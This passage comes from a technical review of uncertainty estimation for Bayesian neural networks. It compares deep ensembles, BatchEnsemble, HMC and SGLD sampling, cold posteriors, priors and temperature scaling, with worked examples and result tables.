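The main experiments did not include MCMC methods, so they show an advantage over local approximations, not over the posterior. A long HMC run can also reach varied functions, and Izmailov and colleagues found that one chain covered most of the variety found by several chains.

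### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They argue that Bayesian averaging gradually selects a single model, because it assumes that one model in the family is true and spreads probability over several only until there is enough data to identify it. An ensemble keeps combining its members however much data there is, which can help if no single model in the family is right.

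Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that an ensemble is a rough way to compute the posterior predictive distribution. With only a few networks to average, it makes sense to choose ones that fit well and differ in their predictions, since near-copies add little. In support of this reading, Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles' predictions were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference were. They also note that an ensemble represents only the modes, not the spread around each one.

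An ensemble can also represent the modes in the wrong proportions. Suppose a posterior has two modes, with 90% of the probability in the first, but half of all random starts lead to each. If the first mode gives a label a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.30, the posterior average is 0.885. A large ensemble gives about 0.625, and adding members doesn't bring it any closer. Weighting each member by the height of the posterior at its weights would not fix this, because the probability in a mode also depends on its width.

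The link to variational inference explains where an ensemble's spread comes from. Up to a constant, the negative ELBO is

E_q[L(w)] − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the distribution over weights. Training an ensemble reduces only the first term. On its own, that term is smallest when every member sits at the best weight setting, so the ensemble stays diverse only because training stops at different local minima. Including the entropy term adds random noise to gradient descent, which gives Langevin dynamics. Wild and colleagues established this connection rigorously in 2023 by treating training as an optimisation over probability distributions.

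When the loss has a single minimum, an ordinary ensemble can miss the uncertainty in the posterior. Suppose one weight has a standard Gaussian prior, and a single measurement y of it has noise variance 1. The posterior has mean y/2 and variance 0.5. Every ensemble member ends at y/2, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero.

Anchored ensembles, which Pearce and colleagues proposed in 2020, address this by drawing an anchor from the prior for each member. Weight decay then pulls the member towards its anchor instead of towards zero. In the example, a member with anchor a ends at (y + a)/2, which gives the correct mean but a variance of 0.25, half the correct value. Adding fresh noise of variance 1 to each member's copy of y would raise the variance to the correct 0.5. This exact match requires a linear Gaussian model, so anchoring is only approximately Bayesian for a neural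 network.

An ordinary ensemble is therefore not a sample from the posterior, although its averaged prediction may be close to the posterior's.

### Getting the same diversity for less

MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov also proposed in 2020, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each of several separately trained networks. This adds spread within each mode, which a deep ensemble lacks. Each network takes as much compute to train, but MultiSWAG may need fewer of them, judging by the CIFAR-100 scores in the previous section.

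Snapshot ensembles reduce training computation by taking all their members from one run. The learning rate (the step size) starts high and falls close to zero, and the network is saved. The rate then rises again to push the weights away from that solution before the next descent. Five cycles of 40 passes through the data take as much computation as one ordinary run of 200 passes. Fort and colleagues found that networks saved along one ordinary training run made similar predictions, so the method depends on each rise in the learning rate moving the weights far enough to reach a different solution. Cyclical SGLD uses a similar schedule and adds Langevin noise.

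BatchEnsemble reduces memory by sharing most of the weights. Member i has the weight table

Wᵢ = W ∘ rᵢsᵢᵀ

where all members share W, and each learns its own short lists rᵢ and sᵢ. The form resembles Flipout, except that training adjusts the lists instead of drawing random signs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need 1.008 million numbers instead of 4 million. Wen, Tran and Ba report in *BatchEnsemble* (2020) that four members of a 32-layer image classifier need 10% more parameters than one network.

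Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and used four members for each method, or four passes for dropout. Disagreement in this table is the mutual information from the entropy split.

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Disagreement on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement on corrupted images |
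|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | – | – |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.176 |

In this set-up, BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble. It saved little time because every member processed every example. In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, the members' weights pointed in almost the same direction, and their predicted classes hardly ever differed.

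Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishing fraction of the weights that a deep ensemble can. This is weaker evidence, because even a small part of the weight space can contain very different functions.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion on tabular data and time series, where ten-member BatchEnsembles largely matched deep ensembles. On California house prices, they held out extreme values of two inputs. On this shifted data, the variance among members' predictions rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for the BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. Both had a mean squared error of about 0.03, so the deep ensemble's variance greatly overstated its error. A single network had a squared error of about 0.29 but predicted a variance of only 0.044.

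Blørstad and colleagues suggest that weight sharing in image networks makes it hard for the members to diverge, but acknowledge that this does not explain the MNIST result. The starting values may also matter. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries of rᵢ and sᵢ from a Gaussian centred on 1, so most were positive. Random signs, which Blørstad and colleagues describe as the original choice, would start the members much further apart.

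Ensemble members can also share every layer except the last. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes an ensemble of output layers with a training term that pushes their predictions apart. This ensemble made predictions faster than the other methods he tested. But like last-layer Laplace, it can't distinguish inputs that the shared layers map to the same features.

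### Sampling from trained networks

A sampling chain that starts from random weights can get stuck in regions where the network fits badly. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, avoid this by training an ensemble first and starting one chain from each member. Each chain then explores the region around one of the different solutions that training found.

Sommer and colleagues' sampler moves through weight space at constant speed. The gradient turns it towards better weights, and a little random noise gradually changes its direction. Unlike HMC, the method has the correct long-run distribution in the limit of small steps even without this noise. It also omits the accept-or-reject step. They argue that the energy error grows with the number of weights, so keeping the acceptance rate fixed would require smaller steps in larger networks. They instead tune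 the step size to keep the energy error per weight low, and accept a small bias. Each chain runs for 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning, then 10,000 steps of sampling, with two full-data gradients per step.

On a bike-rental data set, sampling took 5.4 minutes, about as long as training the ensemble. A comparable method using the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that chooses its own simulation length, took 48 minutes and gave slightly worse predictions. On the smallest data set, the two samplers took about the same time. Results for two image networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, show when several starting points help:

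| Weights in the network | One chain | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,452 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| 61,706 | 91.9% | 91.8% | 92.5% |

In the smaller network, a single chain was much less accurate than the ensembles, so most of the benefit there came from using different starting points. But a single chain matched the deep ensemble in the larger network.

These chains still need gradients over the full data set. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) adapted the sampler to small batches. They proved that batch noise biases the samples when it is stronger in some directions than in others, and reduced this bias by rescaling each weight according to its estimated noise. For larger networks, they also had to guard against unstable steps, so they discarded any step whose energy error was above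 the 98th percentile of a distribution fitted to recent errors. This safeguard doesn't make the samples exact, and the rescaling ignores correlations between weights.

On CIFAR-10, with a network of 11.2 million weights, the new sampler was 91.4% accurate, compared with 90.0% for a deep ensemble. The average log-probability of the correct label was −0.260 for the sampler and −0.303 for the ensemble. Cyclical SGLD did about as well as the new sampler, at 91.4% and −0.258. With a 22-million-weight image transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the new sampler was slightly more accurate than both, at 77.3% compared with 76.9% for the deep ensemble and 76.4% for cyclical SGLD.

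The CIFAR-10 ensemble was a weak baseline. Zamyatin and colleagues' four networks of the same type reached 95.2%, so it is unclear how much sampling would add to an ensemble trained that well.

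## Does a more exact posterior give better predictions?

If approximation error were the main weakness of Bayesian neural networks, a more exact posterior should give better predictions. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), whose samples converge to the exact posterior as the run gets longer. They used larger networks and data sets than earlier HMC studies had.

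### The reference run

Their main network was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier. They trained it on 40,960 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images so that the data would divide evenly among 512 TPU devices. They also removed batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, and data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. Both are common training techniques that make the likelihood harder to interpret.

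Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains from different random weights. Each sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240, for 720 in all. The whole run took as much computation as over 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, about 2,400 times what their deep ensemble of 50 networks needed.

The table compares HMC with methods that use less compute. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The last column is the share of ordinary test images on which a method predicted the same class as HMC. For HMC itself, the column compares one chain with the other two.

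| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same class as HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Cyclical SGLD with momentum | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

HMC beat the deep ensemble in both accuracy and log-likelihood on ordinary images, and also on CIFAR-100 and IMDB, a set of film reviews classified as positive or negative. But cyclical SGLD was just as accurate as HMC on CIFAR-10 with far less computation. HMC's confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy, and the deep ensemble and mean-field inference were better calibrated than HMC.

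HMC was only slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, and a specialised detector was better than both. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, HMC had an AUROC of 0.881 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set), compared with 0.853 for the ensemble. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from the training images, scored 0.991. On the harder task of detecting CIFAR-100 images, HMC scored 0.857, the ensemble 0.853 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.882.

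On corrupted images, HMC had the lowest average accuracy of all the methods. It was about six percentage points behind the ensemble and eight behind SGLD, but its difference from the single network was too small to be meaningful. At high corruption strengths, even the single network beat the average of 720 HMC samples.

### How exact was the reference?

These comparisons depend on whether the chains ran long enough. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with the statistic R̂, which compares the spread of samples pooled from all chains with the spread within each chain. A value near 1 means each chain covers about the same range as the others. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights even where their predictions agreed.

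The chains also disagreed on some predictions, with one chain choosing a different class from the other two on 6% of ordinary test images and 14% of corrupted ones. The deep ensemble disagreed with HMC on 8.5% of ordinary images, and some of that disagreement may come from sampling error in HMC. A finite run also cannot rule out that most of the posterior probability lies in a region no chain has reached. The HMC samples are the best available reference for a network of this size, but they are still an approximation.

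### Weights that the training data never test

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure on corrupted images to the posterior itself, so an undiscovered region is not needed to explain it. Their most striking example is a corruption that makes images look coarsely pixelated. At its highest strength, the images were still recognisable, but ResNet-20 was 44% accurate with HMC, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate.

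The mechanism is easiest to see in MNIST, where many pixels near the edge are zero in every training image. Let wₖ be a first-layer weight on such a pixel. The network always multiplies wₖ by zero during training, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats wₖ as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

p(wₖ, other weights | D) = p(other weights | D) p(wₖ)

If a pixel is zero in every training image, the posterior for the weight wₖ that multiplies it is the same as the prior, however many images there are. The MAP estimate sets wₖ to zero, the peak of its Gaussian prior. If noise makes the pixel nonzero in a test image, the MAP network multiplies it by zero, while each network sampled from the posterior multiplies it by a random weight drawn from the prior.

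In a linear classifier with two classes, this randomness lowers the confidence but leaves the decision alone. Suppose the centre of an image contributes 2 to the logit, which gives label 1 a probability of 0.88. Now 100 edge pixels light up to a value of 0.5, and each has a weight with prior variance 1. They add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the logit, and the averaged probability falls to 0.65. It stays above 0.5 because the noise is as likely to raise the logit as to lower it. (This argument requires the rest of the logit to be fixed or symmetrically distributed. If its distribution is lopsided, the noise can tip a close decision.)

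A hidden layer removes this protection. Suppose the logit is 1 − 2h, where h is the output of a ReLU unit whose input is −1 for the clean image. The unit then outputs zero, and label 1 has a probability of 0.73. Adding the same noise to the unit's input turns the unit on in 42% of sampled networks, usually strongly enough to reverse the prediction. In the other 58%, the unit still outputs zero, so the probability stays at 0.73 instead of rising to offset the reversals. The averaged probability drops to 0.47, which changes the classifier's prediction.

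Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved a more extreme result for ReLU networks whose other weights are bounded. If the formerly dark pixel is bright enough, a sampled network's predicted class generally no longer depends on the rest of the image.

Pixels that are always zero are one case of a broader problem. If two pixels are equal in every training image, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. The same applies to any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so there the combination must be constant in every image patch. Noise breaks these regularities, whereas moving or rotating the image mostly preserves them. This fits the results, since HMC did worst on noise and was most competitive on shifts and rotations.

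A deep ensemble avoids most of the problem because it averages approximate MAP estimates. SWAG and MC dropout also stay close to a MAP estimate. Mean-field inference avoids part of it because independent weights cannot reproduce the posterior's full spread along a diagonal direction, such as the difference between two weights. On MNIST with Gaussian noise, a fully connected network was 43% accurate with HMC, 63% with mean-field inference and 71% with the MAP estimate. All three were about 98% accurate on clean digits. Good results on corrupted images are therefore no evidence that a method approximates the posterior well.

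The same lack of constraint hurts HMC when the training set is very small. With 50 MNIST training images, HMC was 53% accurate and the MAP estimate was 66% accurate. With 1,000 images, they were equally accurate. This is some evidence against Neal's claim that Bayesian methods make complex networks usable on limited data, at least with the standard Gaussian prior.

One could defend the posterior by saying that it correctly reports ignorance about pixels that never varied. But few people believe that an unused corner pixel is likely to be as informative as one in the centre, which is what a prior with equal variances assumes. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues therefore proposed a prior for the first layer with covariance

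αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. A weight direction gets a small variance if the inputs hardly vary along it. For a convolutional network on noisy MNIST, this raised HMC's accuracy from 33% to 58%. It did little for brightened or foggy images, which required another prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights near zero. Each prior corrects for a kind of damage that its designers had in mind.

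### Cold posteriors

A different challenge to the exact posterior came from ordinary test images. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from a sharpened posterior,

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. T = 1 is the Bayesian posterior, a "cold" posterior has T below 1, and as T approaches zero only the MAP estimate remains. In the three-weight classifier, T = ½ squares each posterior probability and rescales them to sum to one. The probability of w = 3 rises from 0.54 to 0.70, and the prediction at x = 1 moves from 0.82 to 0.87. The calculation treats the data as if every example had appeared twice.

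This double counting improved predictions, although Bayes' rule doesn't justify it. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, averaging over the posterior at T = 1 gave worse predictions than a single network with ordinary training. Temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration, and the benefit persisted down to T = 0.0001. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake. They questioned the use of approximating the true posterior more accurately if it predicts badly.

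Poor sampling was an obvious possible cause, because they used a small-batch method related to SGLD. To test this, they generated data from small networks whose weights were drawn from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. Both their sampler and HMC did best at T = 1. Changing the batch size on the real data did not remove the effect, and their analysis suggested that drawing more samples wouldn't either. They concluded that the problem was in the likelihood or the prior.

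#### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues reran the published code on CIFAR-10 with augmentation on and off:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | On | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Batch | Off | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Per image | On | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Per image | Off | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped only when data augmentation was on, regardless of the normalisation used, and the negative log-likelihood showed the same pattern. This is plausibly because flipped and cropped copies of an image carry extra information, but the likelihood still counts each image once. Lowering the temperature gives the data more weight, which partly corrects for this undercounting.

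The IMDB result needs another explanation, since that experiment used no augmentation. With the published code's default settings, Izmailov and colleagues reached 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with 81% that Wenzel and colleagues reported. They also ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. The original IMDB result may therefore be due to the sampler's settings.

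This evidence counts against the claim that Bayesian networks need cold posteriors in general. An engineer still has a reason to use one, because augmentation with T = 0.1 was the best combination in the table, more than four percentage points better than T = 1 without augmentation. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also cites a 2022 argument that the cold posterior effect depends on the architecture and that augmentation does not explain it in every model.

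#### Clean labels and the wrong likelihood

In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue that the usual priors imply too much noise in the labels. Benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR have high-quality labels, so a second label for the same image would add little information. A standard Bayesian network can behave as though the second label would be informative, and lowering the temperature brings it closer to what people believe about the labels. For Gaussian process regression, they show that any positive temperature corresponds to a valid posterior under a different prior, but they found no exact equivalence of this kind for classification.

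*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) argues that the selection of images can have a similar effect. Suppose three people label each image independently and the data set keeps only the images they agree on. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three people choose it is 0.9³, or 0.73. The appropriate likelihood for a retained image is then the cube of the usual one, which is the same as cooling the likelihood to T = ⅓.

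Adlam and colleagues blame the prior and the selection argument concerns the likelihood, but both explanations depend on clean labels. The augmentation experiment is evidence against either being the main cause on CIFAR-10, because the labels were just as clean without augmentation, yet cooling then made predictions worse. However, the experiment compared only T = 1 and T = 0.1, so milder cooling might still help slightly.

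Wenzel and colleagues tested a broader version of the likelihood explanation by removing both data augmentation and batch normalisation from ResNet-20. They called the result slightly inconclusive but reported that the cold posterior effect remained. Izmailov and colleagues judged from the same results that T = 1 was close to optimal.

#### A poor prior

Wenzel and colleagues found more support for a fault in the prior. When they drew the weights of ResNet-20 from a standard Gaussian, a typical draw put nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which nobody would expect of photographs. The benefit of cooling also grew with the depth and width of a fully connected network. But no choice of prior variance removed the effect. Their standard CIFAR-10 set-up included augmentation, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from the prior.

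*Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates the future reward of each action, on a set of small video games called MinAtar. Over 50 runs at each of five temperatures, lower temperatures were associated with higher scores. Curated labels can't explain this, since the agent learns from rewards and its own estimates, not human labels. The paper treats misspecified priors as the problem to fix. It also notes a theoretical result that tempering doesn't affect predictive performance under several conditions, including a large sample. An agent starts with little data, so the prior has more influence on its actions.

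#### Cooling as a repair for the approximation

With variational inference, a low temperature can improve predictions even if the likelihood and prior are both right. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) studies Gaussian posteriors. For these, cooling to temperature T multiplies the covariance of the mean-field approximation by T and leaves its mean unchanged. In the experiments, a suitable temperature recovered the exact posterior's predictions.

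The two-weight example from the section on variational inference shows why, and also where cooling fails. At the input (1, −1), where data are plentiful, the mean-field variance was 0.38 and the exact variance was 0.2. A temperature of 0.53 corrects this. But at (1, 1), an input unlike the training data, the mean-field variance was only a tenth of the exact value, 3.8, and the same temperature roughly halves it. An engineer who chose the temperature by its score on ordinary test data would not notice that the variance had shrunk at such inputs.

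### How much does the prior matter?

The HMC study suggests that the prior's shape matters little. On IMDB, Izmailov and colleagues compared a Gaussian prior, a mixture of two Gaussians and a logistic prior, which has heavier tails. Accuracy was 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%, respectively. Changing the variance of a Gaussian prior over a wide range also had little effect on IMDB or CIFAR-10 results, except that very small variances made them worse. They conclude that the network's architecture influences which functions are plausible more than the prior over its weights does.

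Silvestro and Andermann (2020), in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, found large differences between priors on another task. They left some classes out of training and counted how often the network assigned examples of those classes to a known class with a probability above 95%. The best prior varied by data set:

| Data | Prior with the fewest confident errors on unknown classes |
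|---|---|
| Italian wines | Uniform and Laplace |
| Influenza virus subtypes | Laplace |
| Simulated data | Truncated Cauchy |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian |

The rate of these errors varied between priors by a factor of two on some data sets and by orders of magnitude on the virus data. Accuracy on known classes varied by at most three or four percentage points. The prior that did best on known classes did not reliably do best on unknown ones, so an ordinary validation set, which contains only known classes, would not have been a reliable way to choose between priors for unknown classes.

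Much of the contrast arises because the two studies measured different things. Accuracy on familiar inputs depends mostly on combinations of weights that the data constrain, but predictions for an unknown class can depend on combinations that the data don't constrain. Suppose a classifier has a logit of 6 for familiar inputs, and a second input feature is always zero in training. The probability of label 1 for familiar inputs is then 0.998, whatever the prior on the second weight. If an example of an unknown class has a value of 2 for that feature, a standard Gaussian prior gives an averaged probability of about 0.99, and a uniform prior from −5 to 5 gives 0.80. Only the uniform prior keeps the prediction below the 95% threshold. The always-zero pixel has the same effect, but the extra uncertainty was harmful in that case because the image still showed a known class.

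The priors also differed more in Silvestro and Andermann's study. On IMDB, the Gaussian and logistic priors had the same variance, and the mixture combined that variance with a smaller one. Silvestro and Andermann's priors had variances of 1 for the Gaussian, 2 for the Laplace, about 2.6 for the truncated Cauchy and 8.3 for the uniform, so their comparison mixes the effect of shape with that of width. Their networks were also very small, with 5 to 20 units in each hidden layer, and the MNIST network was trained on only 500 images. It is still uncertain whether large networks are as sensitive to the prior when tested on unknown classes. The HMC study compared its priors on familiar data and also varied the prior's scale on noisy MNIST digits, which still belonged to known classes.

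Silvestro and Andermann suggest adjusting for the prior's influence. A prior over weights can favour some classes before training, as in the ResNet-20 draws, so the same posterior probability can represent different amounts of evidence. They divide the posterior odds of a class by its prior odds and accept a prediction only if this ratio, the Bayes factor, exceeds 150. A class with a posterior probability of 0.93 has a Bayes factor of 53 if its prior probability was 0.20, and 252 if it was 0.05. On the wine, virus and MNIST data, this rule produced fewer confident errors on unknown classes than the 95% threshold did, and on the simulated data it produced about the same number. It also accepted fewer correct predictions on the wine data.

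## Which method gives the most reliable uncertainty for its cost?

Every approximation to the posterior requires extra computation or memory for training or prediction, and each leaves out some of the uncertainty. The table compares six methods from the earlier sections. The third column gives the number of copies of an ordinary network's weights. A pass is one run of an input through a network.

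| Method | Training | Copies of the weights | Passes per prediction | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | One run, often a long one | 2 | Often 20 to 100 | Correlations between weights, and other modes |
| MC dropout | One ordinary run with dropout | 1 | Often 10 to 100 | Other modes, and the narrowing of the posterior as data accumulate |
| Last-layer Laplace | One ordinary run and a pass through the data | 1, plus a covariance for the last layer | 1 | Uncertainty in the features, and other modes |
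| SWAG | One ordinary run and some extra training | K + 2, for K recorded differences | About 30 | Other modes, and directions that training did not explore |
| Deep ensemble | Usually 5 runs | 5 | 5 | The spread around each mode |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | One long run | 1 per saved sample | 1 per saved sample | Modes the chain never reaches |

The computation and memory a deep ensemble needs grow in proportion to its number of members. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that five members were much better than one network and that more than ten added little.

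The most important limit on computation depends on the application. A hospital that classifies a few hundred scans a day can run 100 passes per scan, but a car's detector may have a tenth of a second for each image. Gillis and Trappenberg give their highest rating for uncertainty estimates to methods that train several full networks and reach different modes. They also rate some single-pass methods that measure distance from the training data among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

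### The ranking from 2019

The usual ranking, with deep ensembles first, comes largely from one study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ordinary networks, temperature scaling, MC dropout, mean-field variational inference, ensembles of ten networks, and versions of dropout and variational inference that apply only to the last layer. They used image, text and online advertising data. For the main image tests, they trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, then damaged the test images in the same ways as the later HMC study.

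On lightly damaged images, the methods had similarly low expected calibration errors. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the damage increased, but ensembles stayed the most accurate and had the lowest calibration error under heavy damage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, although accuracy and calibration kept improving slightly as networks were added, up to 50.

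On MNIST, by contrast, mean-field variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had the best Brier score by a wide margin when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted. It was less confident overall than the other methods, and its confident predictions were more often correct. Most of the methods were highly confident even on images that weren't digits.

### Temperature scaling

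Temperature scaling was the cheapest correction in the study. It divides every score by a number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An engineer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out labelled data. (This T changes the network's outputs, whereas the temperature of a cold posterior changes the distribution over the weights.) With T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

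Fitting the temperature T on held-out data can't worsen the log-likelihood on that data, because T = 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged, is one of the choices. With enough held-out data, the same is true of new data from the same source. But the predictions may still be miscalibrated at some confidence levels, because a single temperature can't lower some confidences while raising others.

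Temperature scaling cannot adjust to distribution shift. Suppose a two-class network gives many images a logit of 4, which means 98% confidence, but classifies only 88% of them correctly. Setting the temperature T to 2 lowers the confidence to 88%. If fog then reduces the accuracy on images with that logit to 70%, the confidence stays at 88%. The correct T would now be about 4.7, but finding it would require labelled images taken in fog. In the 2019 study, temperature scaling was well calibrated on lightly damaged images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the damage increased. It was still much better than no correction, though ensembles and dropout tended to be better.

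### Comparing methods after calibration

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that many published comparisons mostly measure which method happened to end training with a good temperature T. They recommend comparing log-likelihoods only after choosing the best T for each method. To do this without extra data, they split the test set in half at random, fit T on each half and score the method on the other, then average the results over five random splits.

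Calibrating every method first greatly reduced the Bayesian methods' apparent advantage. On three large image classifiers, ordinary networks then matched variational inference, KFAC Laplace and dropout in most cases. Calibration could also reverse the order of methods. On ImageNet, averaging an ensemble's predictions over altered copies of each test image lowered its log-likelihood without temperature scaling (T = 1) but raised it at the best temperature.

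To put methods on a common scale, Ashukha and colleagues counted how many separately trained networks an ensemble would need to match each one. Most popular methods averaged dozens of samples but only matched an ensemble of a few networks. A system that makes many predictions could therefore use a small ensemble to get similar results with much less computation per prediction.

They also warn against comparing methods by AUROC for detecting errors, because each classifier makes different errors. Suppose classifier A makes five errors in 100 cases and ranks them no better than chance, so its AUROC is 0.5. Classifier B makes the same five errors, also ranked no better than chance, plus 15 more that it ranks as its most uncertain cases. Its AUROC is 0.875. If B withholds those 15 cases, it is right on 94% of the rest, while A is right on 95% of all 100. This may be why evidential methods ranked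 errors best in the ImageNet benchmark described earlier but lost their lead when scored by accuracy on the answered cases.

These tests used only familiar images, so they don't contradict the finding that ensembles do best on heavily damaged ones. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) raises the possibility that a single larger network might do as well as an ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues had tried a version of this by doubling the number of filters in ordinary and dropout networks, and found no benefit under medium or heavy damage. But doubling the filters gives a network only about four times as many weights, while their ensembles had ten times as many, so an even larger network might still match them. On familiar images, Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.95 between accuracy and calibrated log-likelihood, so a single network as accurate as an ensemble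 would probably have a similar one.

### Tests with a known answer

Ries and colleagues also tested dropout, variational inference and resampled ensembles on their simulated data, where the true class probabilities are known. They fitted each method to 100 data sets, using networks with two hidden layers of ten units.

| Method | Share of 90% intervals containing the true probability | Average width | Expected calibration error |
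|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 91% | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble with resampled data | 84% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| MC dropout | 67% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Variational inference | 59% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 48% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The deep ensemble's intervals were too narrow even with 100 members. All members train on the same examples and differ only in their random starts, so their spread doesn't measure how much predictions would change with a different sample of data. Training each member on its own resample of the data corrected most of this problem without extra computation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had advised against resampling because it made predictions worse, but they did not test intervals of this kind.

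Variational inference had the widest intervals and still missed the true probability 41% of the time, so many of its intervals must have been in the wrong place. Ries and colleagues say that the method was difficult to train and that other software might do better.

The choice of method can change how much an analyst has to check. In a simulated aerial scene with hidden targets, Ries and colleagues counted the pixels whose 80% interval for the probability of a target lay entirely below 0.2 or above 0.8. An analyst might leave these pixels to the computer. Markov chain Monte Carlo put 81% of the test pixels in this group, compared with 71% for a deep ensemble and 27% for variational inference. The scene had more than 1.5 million test pixels, so even the gap between the first two methods is about 150,000 pixels.

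Sheinkman and Wade, in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, reached the opposite conclusion about variational inference. They compared mean-field variational inference with HMC by fitting networks to 500 noisy points on the curve y = sin(10x)x². With one hidden layer, HMC had the lower error at every width they tried, from 20 to 2,000 units. But its 95% intervals for the curve were too narrow, and the mean-field intervals were better in almost every case. At test points outside the training range, HMC's intervals contained almost none of the true values.

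The two studies probably disagree because one study's chains explored the posterior better than the other's. Sheinkman and Wade suggest that their HMC chains mixed poorly, moving too little between modes. If so, the intervals are narrow because the sampler failed, and the exact posterior might be much wider. HMC's predictions with ReLU units also got worse as they added layers, while mean-field predictions generally improved. HMC took more than 15 times as long to run with six layers as with one.

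Mean-field inference failed in one setting, when the hidden layer had at least 1,000 sigmoid units (which apply the logistic function). Its predictions returned to the prior, as Coker and colleagues had also found with tanh units.

One HMC run on the smallest ReLU network took as long as 35 mean-field runs, so Sheinkman and Wade also tried combining ten mean-field fits from different random starts. They compared equal weights with stacking, which chooses the weights wₖ that maximise

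(1/N) Σₙ ln Σₖ wₖ p(yₙ | D without example n, fit k)

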